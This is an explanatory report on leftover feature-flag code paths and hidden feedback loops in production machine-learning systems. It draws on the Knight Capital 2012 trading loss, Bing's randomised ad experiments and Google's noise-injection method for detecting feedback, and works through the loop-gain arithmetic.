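# Dead experimental code and hidden feedback loops in production AI systems

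## What dead code paths and hidden feedback loops are

Dead code paths and hidden feedback loops are two faults that build up in production AI systems, meaning those in live use. A dead code path is a route through a program, often left over from an experiment, that nobody means to use any more but that can still run. A hidden feedback loop exists when a model's outputs return to it by a route its operators have not mapped, often through users or another system. Google engineers first described the two together in 2014 and 2015 as forms of technical debt, the extra work that a shortcut in building software creates later.

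An invented online shop that sells outdoor clothing will serve as the example for both dead code paths and hidden feedback loops. The shop fills its front page using a recommender, a model that picks which products each visitor sees first. The recommender's program has ten feature flags, which are settings that switch a code path on or off without anyone installing new code. Every Sunday night the shop retrains the model on the past week's clicks.

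### How an experiment becomes a leftover branch

Suppose a developer at the shop wants to know whether visitors click more when the front page favours products popular in their own region. She could build a second recommender with its own data supply and logging. It is far cheaper to add a branch to the one already running, because, as Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, point out, none of the surrounding machinery then needs rework. Her change amounts to a few lines:

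```
if flag_is_on("regional_ranking"):
    products = rank_by_region(visitor)
else:
    products = rank_by_clicks(visitor)
```

A code path is one route that execution can take through a program, depending on its conditions and settings. The new flag has created two. During the experiment, the shop sends half its visitors down each path and compares the clicks. Hodgson (2017) writes in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, a standard practitioner's guide, that such a flag is useful for hours or weeks. The experiment has to run long enough to produce a statistically significant result, but if it runs much longer, other changes to the system start to spoil the comparison.

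After three weeks, regional ranking has shown no gain, so the product manager turns the flag off for everyone. The condition and the function behind it are still in the program. If regional ranking had won, she would have turned the flag on for everyone, and the old click ranking would now be the unused code.

Deleting the losing side of an experiment adds no feature, and it takes more work than adding it did. A developer quoted in *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) says of the promised clean-up, "it will be done next week, but it's always next week." *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that at the delivery company DoorDash, removing even a simple on/off flag requires coordinated edits in 3 to 20 files. Engineers there estimate the manual work at one to two hours per flag. They also have to check which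 setting the live system uses, because it may differ from the default in the code. DoorDash had over 56,000 flags in 2026 and was adding about 2,300 a month. It classed 1,659 of them, about 3 per cent, as stale, mainly meaning that nobody had modified the flag for 90 days while the code still referred to it. By the engineers' estimate, removing those flags by hand would take well over a thousand hours.

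Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, measured the backlog of flags over several years in two large open-source projects whose rules call for removing flags once a feature has settled. In Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, the version history recorded 603 additions and 448 removals in eight and a half years, leaving 155 flags in place. GitLab, a software development platform, had 403 left after five years. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab. The Kubernetes totals include several changes that only reformatted or re-sorted existing flags, so the share actually retired is probably lower than the totals suggest. The comparison with AI systems is limited to the habit of adding flags faster than removing them, because neither project is an AI system and neither set of flags consists mainly of experiments.

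An old code path is not necessarily dead. Hodgson describes flags that operators deliberately keep for years, such as "kill switches" that turn off a resource-intensive feature, like a recommendations panel, under heavy load. In the code, a kill switch that nobody has touched in years looks much like a forgotten experiment. They differ in whether anyone still intends to use them, and that is seldom written down.

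### Dead paths, unreachable code and latent faults

CWE's *Dead Code*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines dead code as code that can never execute. This report calls that unreachable code instead. If the shop's developer had left some lines after the point where the function always returns its answer, no flag or visitor could make them run, and they would do no harm at run time. The regional ranking, however, can run again if one setting is changed.

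Even unreachable code is not always harmless. MITRE's catalogue lists a bug in Apple's software for secure connections in which a misplaced jump instruction made the check of a website's certificate unreachable. The bug caused harm because those lines were supposed to run.

A dead code path can start running again in several ordinary ways. An engineer restores last year's settings file after a disk failure. Another reuses the flag name `regional_ranking` and overlooks one place where the old code still reads it. Or the service that stores the flags stops responding, and the program falls back on defaults hard-coded years ago.

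By then the path may no longer work. If the shop replaced its region codes a year after the experiment, and updated only the parts of the program it knew to be in use, the regional ranking would still expect the old codes. This is a latent fault, a defect that has no effect until some other change or input triggers it. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a manual from the US standards institute, distinguishes a fault, which is a difference between the program and a correct one, from a failure, which is a wrong result. A fault may produce no failures, depending on the inputs and the path that execution takes. The shop's fault would have arisen after the developer wrote the branch, because the surrounding code changed and the branch did not.

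### Counting the combinations

Testing is the obvious safeguard. The time it takes depends more on the number of flags than on the number of branches, because each flag has two positions and so doubles the number of configurations. Ten flags allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, and twenty allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If one full test of the recommender takes ten minutes, the shop can test every configuration of ten flags in about a week, but twenty flags would take about twenty years. No one tests for that long, so most configurations of a system with many flags have never run anywhere.

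The raw count exaggerates the danger. Hodgson argues that most flags do not interact, and that a team can manage by testing a few configurations: the current live settings with the flags it is about to release turned on, the same settings with those flags off, and perhaps one with every flag on. NIST found that in one NASA application, a single setting or input value triggered 67 per cent of the failures, combinations of two or fewer accounted for 93 per cent, and combinations of three or fewer for 98 per cent. Across the systems NIST examined, no failure needed more than six. For ten flags, a well-chosen set of 13 tests covers every combination of settings for any three.

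These ways of running fewer tests help least with dead paths. If the shop switched a flag on for good two years ago, the dead path is the "off" side. Hodgson's first configuration has that flag on, because the live system does. The second turns off only the flags due for release, and the third has everything on, so none of them runs the old side. NIST's 13 tests would run it, but only if the shop still lists the flag among those worth testing. The tests would also need a correct answer to compare with, which the manual calls the most glaring problem of all. A ranking of rain jackets never had a single correct answer, and there may be nobody left who remembers what a reasonable ranking looked like under a method the shop dropped two years ago.

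### Direct and hidden feedback loops

The second fault can occur without old code. Visitors can click only on what the front page shows them. If the model puts rain jackets at the top this week, they collect clicks, and on Sunday the model learns from those clicks that people like rain jackets. This is a direct feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data that the same model later learns from or reads. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same structure in hiring and lending. A hiring model gets performance data only on the candidates the firm hired, and a lending model gets repayment data only on people who received a loan.

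The shop's engineers know about that loop because they built the retraining. They may not know that the marketing team has found a log file of the recommender's scores and uses it to choose products for the Thursday newsletter. When subscribers click through to the shop, their clicks enter the same weekly training data as everyone else's. This creates a hidden feedback loop, in which the model's high scores for rain jackets lead to clicks that are then treated as independent customer interest. Sculley and colleagues call a system like the newsletter an undeclared consumer, meaning one that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model, and they name such consumers as a source of hidden loops.

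Sculley and colleagues call a feedback loop hidden only when two systems influence each other through the outside world. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) also use the word for a single model that learns from its own earlier predictions, such as a house-price model whose training data include purchases it recommended. This report calls a loop hidden when its operators don't know about it, so the newsletter loop is still a loop, but no longer a hidden one, once someone draws it on a diagram.

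### Loop gain

How much a loop matters depends on its loop gain, *b*, which is the fraction of a change in one round's output that reappears in the next round's output. Suppose a banner raises the rain jackets' share of front-page places from 10 to 12 per cent for one week, and the shop then removes the banner. This one-off push, *d*, is 2 percentage points. If *b* is 0.5, the extra clicks lead the retrained model to keep 1 of those points the following week, half a point the week after, and so on. After *t* rounds, *b*ᵗ × *d* remains.

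The total over all weeks is S = *d* + *bd* + *b*²*d* + … . Everything after the first term is *b* times the whole series, so S = *d* + *b*S, which gives S = *d*/(1 − *b*). This holds when *b* is between 0 and 1. If *b* is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the sum has no limit.

| Loop gain *b* | Left after 4 weeks | Left after 10 weeks | Total over all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06*d* | 0.001*d* | 2*d* |
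| 0.9 | 0.66*d* | 0.35*d* | 10*d* |
| 1.0 | *d* | *d* | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1.46*d* | 2.59*d* | no limit |

The same formula applies to a persistent push. If a bug adds 2 points every week, the rain jackets' share settles at *d*/(1 − *b*) above its starting level, where the weekly addition balances the weekly fading. That is 4 points at a gain of 0.5 and 20 points at a gain of 0.9, so a gain less than twice as large makes the final distortion five times as large. An unnoticed extra route such as the newsletter can matter so much because it raises *b* in a range where the total is very sensitive to it.

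A hidden feedback loop can also prolong the effects of a dead code path. Suppose the old regional ranking runs by accident for one afternoon. The engineers switch it off, the front page returns to normal, and they close the matter. But the afternoon's clicks are in the training data, and at a gain of 0.9, more than half of their first effect on the model is still there six weeks later.

Some loops push against the original change. If heavily recommended jackets sell out and the shop drops sold-out goods from the front page, a rise this week causes a fall next week, and *b* is negative. At *b* = −0.5 the total is two thirds of *d*, so the loop damps the push. Engineers call the amplifying kind positive and the damping kind negative, whether or not the result is welcome. Pagan and colleagues warn against using these labels to judge stability. A negative loop with *b* below −1 swings more and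 more widely, while a positive loop may settle because it reaches a limit, such as when rain jackets fill the whole front page. A constant *b* is also a simplification. Veprikov and colleagues link the strength of the effect to how heavily people use a model's predictions and how closely they follow them, and both can change from month to month.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses both

A monitoring dashboard for the shop would typically chart requests, errors, response times and clicks. A dead code path adds nothing to these charts because no requests pass through it. Its error count is zero, the same as for a path that is in use and runs without errors.

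A slow loop leaves traces, but they are in the figures the shop uses as its baseline. For example, an alarm might sound when the rain jackets' share differs by more than 3 points from its average over the previous four weeks. If a loop lifts the share by half a point a week, the share stays only 1.25 points above that average, so the alarm never sounds, even though the share rises 26 points in a year. Sculley and colleagues observe that all loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when a team seldom updates its models.

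Accuracy measures can also mislead. In the mathematical model of Veprikov and colleagues, a positive loop can end with prediction errors shrinking towards zero, so a chart of those errors would show steady improvement. Users who leave can have a similar effect. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. These customers stop using the product, and later data come from the people it serves well.

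Comparing with a fixed date in the past would show the shop's 26 points but not their cause, which might have been a wet year. Data can shift because of outside events or because of the system itself, and a chart of the shift looks the same either way.

### Accident and attack

The failures described so far were accidental, but someone could also cause them deliberately, and the two risks need separate estimates. An accident happens only when a particular combination of settings occurs, and NIST's finding that failures rarely need more than a few factors is reassuring about accidents. But someone attacking the shop can look for a rare combination and set it deliberately. Hodgson notes that some systems let testers override a flag for a single request, through a cookie or an addition to the web address, and a curious or malicious visitor may be able to do the same.

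Attackers exploit feedback loops through the data. A jacket maker who pays for fake clicks is practising data poisoning, which means deliberately placing data where a model will learn from it in order to change its behaviour. The loop amplifies the effect of those clicks. At a gain of 0.9, clicks that would move the share by 1 point without the loop eventually move it by 10 if they are repeated every week.

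Many feedback loops fall between accident and sabotage. Pagan and colleagues use the term "adversarial feedback loop" whenever people respond strategically to a model's decisions. One of their examples is a loan applicant who opens several credit lines only to look better on paper. The applicant doesn't hack the system and may not wish the lender any harm, but the lender's next model is still trained on a record the applicant shaped to get approved.

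## 2003 to 2012: unused code at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, after a code path it had stopped using nine years earlier began to run again. Knight carried out share orders for retail brokers, and its trades made up about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

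### How Power Peg lost its stopping rule

The old code was part of SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to stock exchanges. SMARS received a customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent out one or more smaller child orders, depending on how many shares were available to trade. Knight stopped using one of its functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the live servers, where a flag could still switch it on.

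Power Peg had to know when to stop. As the exchanges filled its child orders, a counter added up the shares, and once the total reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg sent no more. A simplified sketch of that logic looks like this:

```
filled = 0
while filled < parent_order.shares:
    send_child_order()
    filled = filled + shares_just_traded()
```

In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS sequence to use it in another application. This disabled the count inside Power Peg. In the sketch, the change is like removing the last line. `filled` stays at zero, so the condition for sending another child order is always true. If a customer wanted 500 shares and each child order bought 100, the altered version would keep sending child orders indefinitely instead of stopping after five.

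Nobody retested Power Peg after the move. The fault stayed latent for seven years because nobody switched Power Peg on.

### A reused flag and a missed server

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for trading small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and Knight reused Power Peg's old flag to switch it on. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

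Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Reusing a flag can reactivate dead code even if the new version eventually reaches every server. During any staged installation, old and new versions run side by side, and a reused flag triggers different code in each. Knight's servers were in this mixed state for several days in July, apparently without harm, since the exchange's programme had not started and there was no reason to set the flag on orders. The SEC does not explain why Knight reused the flag.

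When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It averaged nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

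Trading on this scale moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight's losses appear to have arisen when it sold the overpriced shares back at lower prices (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). The exchange cancelled some trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to absorb nearly all the rest (Los Angeles Times, *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*).

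Knight Capital put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs, in its results for the third quarter of 2012. It raised $400 million from investors on 6 August 2012 to restore its capital, and merged with its competitor Getco in July 2013.

### The warnings and the response

The first warnings came before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., SMARS was processing a separate group of orders meant for early trading. In response, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The emails went to a group of Knight staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review messages of this type. The word "disabled" could also have reassured a reader who knew that Power Peg was an old function.

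It is hard to tell how serious a failure the 97 unread warnings were without knowing what else was in those inboxes. John Allspaw, an engineer who specialises in web operations, makes this point in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He asks whether the system had ever sent such emails before and whether the people who received them trusted them, neither of which the SEC's order covers.

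After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in Knight's 33 Account. This account held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order, including the ones Power Peg was producing. It also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders.

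Staff were watching the account through PMON, a monitoring tool that sent no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits, so staff had to know the limit to see that the account had passed it. During heavy trading, PMON fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. SMARS had no check that compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. Knight's price check measured only how far an order's price was from the market price, and it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212.

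Knight's engineers searched for the cause while SMARS remained connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Allspaw points out that returning to the last working version is an unsurprising response to trouble after an installation. But a rollback is safe only if the older version can handle current inputs, and here it made matters worse. The older version contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those seven servers too.

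In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, George Michaels, a former bank technologist outside the firm, guessed from the trading pattern that the algorithm was failing to register completed trades. Engineers can disconnect a system without knowing why it is failing, but the SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

Deciding to disconnect a system is harder than it looks afterwards. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. Commentators who knew that no disaster had followed called the halt unnecessary. Staff who stop a system early enough to prevent a large loss may never be able to prove that the loss would have happened.

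### What the SEC found missing

The SEC brought the case under its 2010 rule requiring brokers with direct market access to control the risks of that access, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC found that Knight lacked controls to prevent the activation of "code no longer intended for use in Knight's current operations" still on servers connected to the market. Knight also had no written protocol for testing unused code after its engineers had made use of it, as they did when they took the counter from Power Peg in 2005.

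Knight had reviewed its controls before the accident. The first review, in 2011, mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, a method that could not reveal missing ones. Later reviews did not consider whether unused code on the servers needed controls.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out prices based on it when the market opened on Monday. Knight changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but did not look more broadly at how it would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

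These findings come from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them. Allspaw argues that engineers should not treat the order as a postmortem, since a regulator's task is to compare a firm's conduct with the rules. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, but the order doesn't explain why he believed it. The order is therefore much better evidence of what happened than of why it happened.

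### How far the case applies to AI systems

SMARS followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, and nothing in the SEC's order suggests that Knight retrained it on its own trades, so the fault could not persist in a model after the code was removed. The SEC describes Power Peg as a function that Knight had used and then discontinued, not as an experiment. In their account of technical debt, Sculley and colleagues write that the loss was "apparently" due to obsolete experimental code paths, but the SEC press release they cite (2013) doesn't mention an experiment either.

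The mislabelling does not affect the mechanism, since a flag can restart either kind of code. The case cannot show how often flags restart unused code, because it became famous for the size of the loss.

The Knight case is weaker evidence about feedback loops. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), written before the cause was known, reported that other firms' trading programs detected the surge and joined in. If Knight's orders then responded to the resulting price changes, that would have been a feedback loop through the market. The SEC found that Knight's trades moved prices and affected other traders, but it made no finding about such a loop.

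### Would one control have been enough?

Allspaw objects to "if only" reasoning about accidents because listing what people failed to do doesn't explain why they acted as they did. Comparing safeguards can still help. Deleting Power Peg earlier or giving the new code its own flag would probably have prevented the whole loss. A deployment check would have caught the missed server, but rolling back the code would still have been dangerous. An output limit would not have prevented the fault, but it would have kept the loss small.

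Deleting unused code is safer before its flag is reused. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same installation that reused its flag, so when the technician missed the eighth server, that server kept the old code and did not receive the new code. If Knight had removed Power Peg in a separate release months earlier, the flag would not have reactivated it. A technician could have missed a server during that release too, but the accident would then have required missing the same server twice. The rollback would also have been harmless, because the previous version would no longer have contained Power Peg.

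In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, on jrvarma.in, J. R. Varma considers the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005 the biggest mistake and the missing check in 2012 perhaps the least serious. A retest could have exposed the broken counter. But Knight would have had to spend time testing a function it had stopped using two years earlier, and repairing the function would have made sense only if Knight wanted to keep it.

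Using a new flag would probably have been the easiest fix. The old code on the eighth server would not have responded to it. Some customers' orders might have missed the new programme or failed, but Power Peg would have stayed off, both at the opening and after the rollback. But the broken function would have remained in the code, and something else could have set the old flag later.

The SEC writes that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the events of that day. Such a check would have ensured that all eight servers had the new code, but it would not have made the previous version safe. If the new code had later shown an unrelated problem during trading, removing it would have started Power Peg on all eight servers at once.

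Of these safeguards, only an output limit would have worked even if nobody remembered Power Peg or noticed the missed server. Knight's unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares oversold. If they grew at an even rate, they passed the 33 Account's $2 million limit within the first second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000. With the limit enforced, the loss would have been somewhat higher than that, because orders already sent would still have gone through. A limit that low might also have stopped legitimate trading on other days, and the SEC gives no figures for estimating how often.

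Varma disputes the SEC's demand for controls inside SMARS. He argues that code called only by other code does not normally repeat earlier checks, and he compares the demand to making every routine in a program ask for the customer's password again. This is a fair objection to checking incoming orders twice, but Knight's incoming orders were valid and the error arose inside SMARS, so no earlier check could have caught it. A reader who commented on Allspaw's Kitchen Soap post argues for an independent gateway that can limit the damage. A gateway between the router and the market could compare the shares going out with the shares customers had asked for, even when the router's own count was broken.

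## 2013 to 2014: detecting an unknown loop by adding noise

A feedback loop may never produce a sign as visible as the unwanted shares that Knight's staff saw piling up soon after the market opened. In 2013 four researchers at Google proposed a way to detect a loop without knowing the path it takes. The operator adds a small random amount to every published prediction, then checks whether the model's later predictions vary with those amounts.

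### Why correlation proves nothing

A simpler check would be to compare this week's predictions with next week's. Suppose the outdoor shop's recommender scores every product, and products that score high this week usually score high next week. A loop could cause that, but a good jacket could also score high in both weeks because customers keep liking it.

Scores can closely resemble the previous week's without any loop. Suppose the scores vary across products with a standard deviation of 2, and predicting next week's score from this week's leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope of the line relating the two weeks is then √(1 − 0.5²/2²), or about 0.97. An engineer who mistook that slope for the loop gain would conclude that every one-off push grows to about thirty times its original size.

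*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a real example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It uses 4,000 result pages, each with at least two advertisements above the search results, to examine whether a strong first advertisement helps or hurts the second. The table shows the share of pages on which users clicked the second advertisement.

| Predicted click rate of first ad | All pages | Pages with a low prediction for second ad | Pages with a high prediction for second ad |
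|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

A strong first advertisement seems to help the second across all pages but hurt it within each group of similar pages. This is probably because people searching for something to buy click more on every advertisement, and Bing's model predicts high click rates for both advertisements on their pages. Splitting the pages into groups removes some of the effect of this common cause, but another cause that nobody has thought of could reverse the result again.

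### Random changes in Bing's advertising

A random change avoids this problem because it has no common cause with anything else. Bottou and colleagues randomised the minimum score that an advertisement needed to appear above Bing's search results. For each page, the system multiplied the usual minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 per cent of cases. They collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks.

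The researchers could use these pages to estimate the effect of a minimum that Bing had not adopted. For a lower minimum, they gave more weight to the pages that had happened to draw low multipliers. The estimates closely matched what happened on a separate group of pages where Bing had lowered the minimum by about 18 per cent. The randomised pages showed slightly more advertisements above the search results than untouched pages did, with no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

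The Bing experiment measured only immediate effects. The system drew a new number for each page, regardless of user, so the experiment could not show how people respond to weeks of irrelevant advertisements or how advertisers change their bids. The researchers call this restriction an isolation assumption and say it needs constant scrutiny. They also had to know in advance which setting to vary and which results to measure, but the operators of a system with a hidden loop do not know this.

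### Feedback as a difference between two outcomes

Google's search-advertising team had a classifier that predicted which pairs of searches and advertisements had a certain property. The researchers nickname this property "shoppiness" in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers of *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. In their example, human raters label about 100,000 pairs once to train the classifier. After that, it receives new data, such as how often people click each advertisement, but no new labels.

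Suppose an engineer on another team hears of the classifier and adds seller ratings to the advertisements it marks as shoppy. The ratings attract clicks, which raise the scores further, much as the newsletter does at the outdoor shop. But this model never retrains, so the loop runs entirely through its input data. Without new labels, the team cannot systematically measure whether the scores are still right. Fear of such loops had already delayed some collaborations between teams.

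Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Statistical Predictors*, spent months on definitions of feedback that led to unsolvable estimation problems. The one they settled on compares two possible outcomes for the same item:

feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅]

Here ŷₜ is the model's prediction in round *t*. The square brackets show what the model published in that round, and ∅ means it published nothing. Feedback is therefore the next prediction minus what it would have been if the model had not published the current one.

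No one can observe both outcomes for the same item. Switching the model off for some items would reveal the second, but other software often depends on an old model so heavily that engineers can't say what should happen without it. The researchers instead assume that feedback is additive, so that publishing a value *y* adds some amount *f*(*y*) to whatever the next prediction would have been:

ŷₜ₊₁[*y*] = ŷₜ₊₁[∅] + *f*(*y*)

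In the simplest case *f*(*y*) = *by*, where *b* is the loop gain.

### Measuring the gain with noise

The model now publishes ŷₜ + ν instead of ŷₜ, where ν is a small random number drawn separately for each item. The next prediction becomes:

ŷₜ₊₁ = ŷₜ₊₁[∅] + *b*ŷₜ + *b*ν

The noise ν came from a random number generator, so it is unrelated to the first two terms. If the researchers use linear regression to fit a straight line to the next predictions against the noise, the slope estimates *b*.

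The outdoor shop could toss a coin for each product, adding 0.1 to its score for heads and subtracting 0.1 for tails. This creates a gap of 0.2 between the two groups. If the heads group scores 0.01 higher on average the following week, and the difference is too large to be chance, the gain is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The coin tosses could have affected the later scores only through the scores the shop published.

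Everyone who uses the scores has to receive the noisy version. Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, specify that other teams should never receive the raw value. The shop could easily get this wrong because its marketing team picks newsletter products from a log file. If the program added noise to the scores it sent to the front page but logged the original scores, the noise wouldn't affect the newsletter, and the test would miss the feedback loop that runs through it.

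A positive result shows that a loop exists and how strong it is, but not which route it takes. The shop could narrow the search by adding one set of random numbers to the front-page scores and a different set to the log file. If next week's scores correlated with the noise added to the log file, the loop would run through someone who reads that file.

### How small a loop the test can find

The first theorem of Wager and colleagues gives the precision of the estimated gain. Its standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is approximately:

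standard error = σ / (σ_ν × √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of predictions, σ_ν is the standard deviation of the added noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the next predictions from all other causes. The estimate becomes more precise with more predictions or more added noise, and less precise with more variation from other causes.

With 100,000 predictions, added noise of 0.1 and the natural variation of 2 from the earlier example, the standard error is 2/(0.1 × √100,000), or about 0.063. A real gain of 0.05 is smaller than that, so a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would miss it about seven times in eight.

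Most of that variation is predictable, however, because a product with a high score this week will probably have one next week too. The second theorem uses this predictability. The researchers first calculate the next prediction they would expect from the current one before noise is added, then fit the line only to the difference between the expected and actual values. This cannot bias the estimate, because the noise is unrelated to the current prediction. If it reduces the unexplained variation from 2 to 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.016. The same gain of 0.05 is then more than three standard errors from zero, and the test would detect it nearly nine times in ten.

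A loop with a gain of 0.05 raises the total effect of a one-off push by only about 5 per cent, so a large operator could notice a loop well before it became serious. A small shop with 2,000 products could not, because its standard error after one week would be 0.11 and it would need 50 weeks to collect 100,000 scores. The researchers told the NeurIPS reviewers that the method can combine predictions made at different times, but a loop could change a lot in a year.

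### Loops that begin at a threshold

Few real feedback loops are linear. The marketing team may put a product in the newsletter only if its score is above zero, so a small rise matters a great deal just below zero and hardly at all elsewhere. Wager and colleagues therefore estimate the whole curve *f*. They again start with the actual next prediction and subtract the value they would expect given the current one. They then look for the curve that best explains the remainder, comparing its height at each published score with its average height over all the noise that the item might have drawn.

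They tested this in six simulations, one of them without feedback, using 100,000 pairs of predictions in each. The natural variation was 0.5 and the added noise 0.25. The estimated curves followed the true ones in all six, though less closely at high scores, where there were few examples.

The researchers allowed the curves in these simulations to jump at a score of zero because that was where their classifier changed its answer. Someone looking for an unmapped loop may not know where the other team has set its threshold. A jump somewhere else would probably show up as a gentle slope, which still reveals a loop but gives a poor idea of its shape.

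The method also can't measure feedback that is the same for every item. If publishing scores raised all of them equally, the difference between the heads and tails groups would not change. The researchers therefore set the average feedback to zero, which they admit is rather arbitrary.

### The pilot used a planted loop

The researchers published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference as *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014). Its abstract mentions a pilot study "using a predictive system currently deployed as a part of a search engine." In the pilot, the researchers added artificial feedback to historical data, so they did not find a loop in live traffic.

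The classifier was a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of an item's features. Wager and colleagues fit it on half of about 100,000 log records and used the other half to simulate feedback. They simulated five periods with added noise of 0.1. About six rules created the loop. Each rule raised one of an item's features by a random amount in the next period if that feature was already high and the published score was above zero.

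The researchers designed these rules to break the additive assumption by making the effect depend on the feature as well as the score. The method still recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the feedback's average size was well within the classifier's ordinary noise. But the usual formula understated the error in the estimates, so the researchers had to judge it by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data, of which they used only ten. A standard error such as the 0.016 above may therefore be too small for a real system.

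One NeurIPS reviewer complained that without knowing the classifier's natural variation, readers could not tell whether noise of 0.1 was a tiny or a large distortion. The researchers replied that the company would not let them share more detail, because spammers who understood the classifier "could steal lots of money".

### Slow loops and effects on other items

The method detects only effects that appear in the next round. If the newsletter goes out two weeks after the marketing team reads the scores, it can't affect the next week's scores. Two NeurIPS reviewers raised this problem, and Chamandy and colleagues later stated the one-round limit as an assumption.

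The shop could keep its record of the noise and compare it with scores from two, three or ten weeks later. That would work if the whole effect arrived in one week, but an effect spread over many weeks would be hard to detect. If a gain of 0.05 arrives in equal parts over ten weeks, each week's part is 0.005, about a third of the standard error of 0.016. Adding up the ten estimates doesn't help, because the standard error of the total is about 0.05, as large as the gain itself.

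Leaving each product's noise unchanged for ten weeks would work better. The parts of the effect would accumulate, and by the end the full effect would be detectable, with roughly the original standard error. But a jacket that drew tails would stay at a disadvantage for ten weeks instead of one.

Effects that spread from one item to another are harder to detect. The theory of Wager and colleagues treats the model's weights as fixed, but the shop retrains its model every Sunday. After retraining, clicks on one rain jacket can raise the scores of all rain jackets. With 400 rain jackets, the separate coin tosses nearly cancel out and the average push to the whole group is only about 0.005, so the test could miss the loop that matters most to the shop.

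The shop could instead toss one coin for each category, but 100 categories would give it only 100 independent observations. Even if the unexplained variation in a category's average score were as low as 0.1, the standard error would be 0.1, twice the gain the shop was trying to detect.

Competition between products causes the opposite error. The front page has a fixed number of places, so a jacket that moves up pushes another down. The test compares the two jackets and counts both movements as feedback, so it could report a loop even if raising every jacket's score together would change nothing.

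### What the noise costs

In a logistic regression, the score is usually in log-odds, where zero means a probability of 50 per cent. Adding 0.1 to a score of zero raises the probability to 52.5 per cent. On a shop's front page, noise of this size might swap two products with nearly equal scores. A lender that used the same noise would turn down a few borderline applicants by chance. Halving the noise would make such cases rarer, but the lender would then need four times as many predictions for the same precision.

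An operator who has measured a loop might cancel it by subtracting the estimated feedback from each new prediction. This requires adding noise indefinitely to keep the estimate up to date. Wager and colleagues give formulas for the average squared error with and without the correction. For scores that average zero with a standard deviation of 2, ignoring a gain of 0.05 adds an error of 0.05² × 4 = 0.01. Correcting it with noise of standard deviation 0.1 adds slightly more, with 0.1² = 0.01 from the noise and about 0.001 from errors in the estimated gain. At a gain of 0.3, ignoring the loop adds 0.36, while correcting it still adds only about 0.011.

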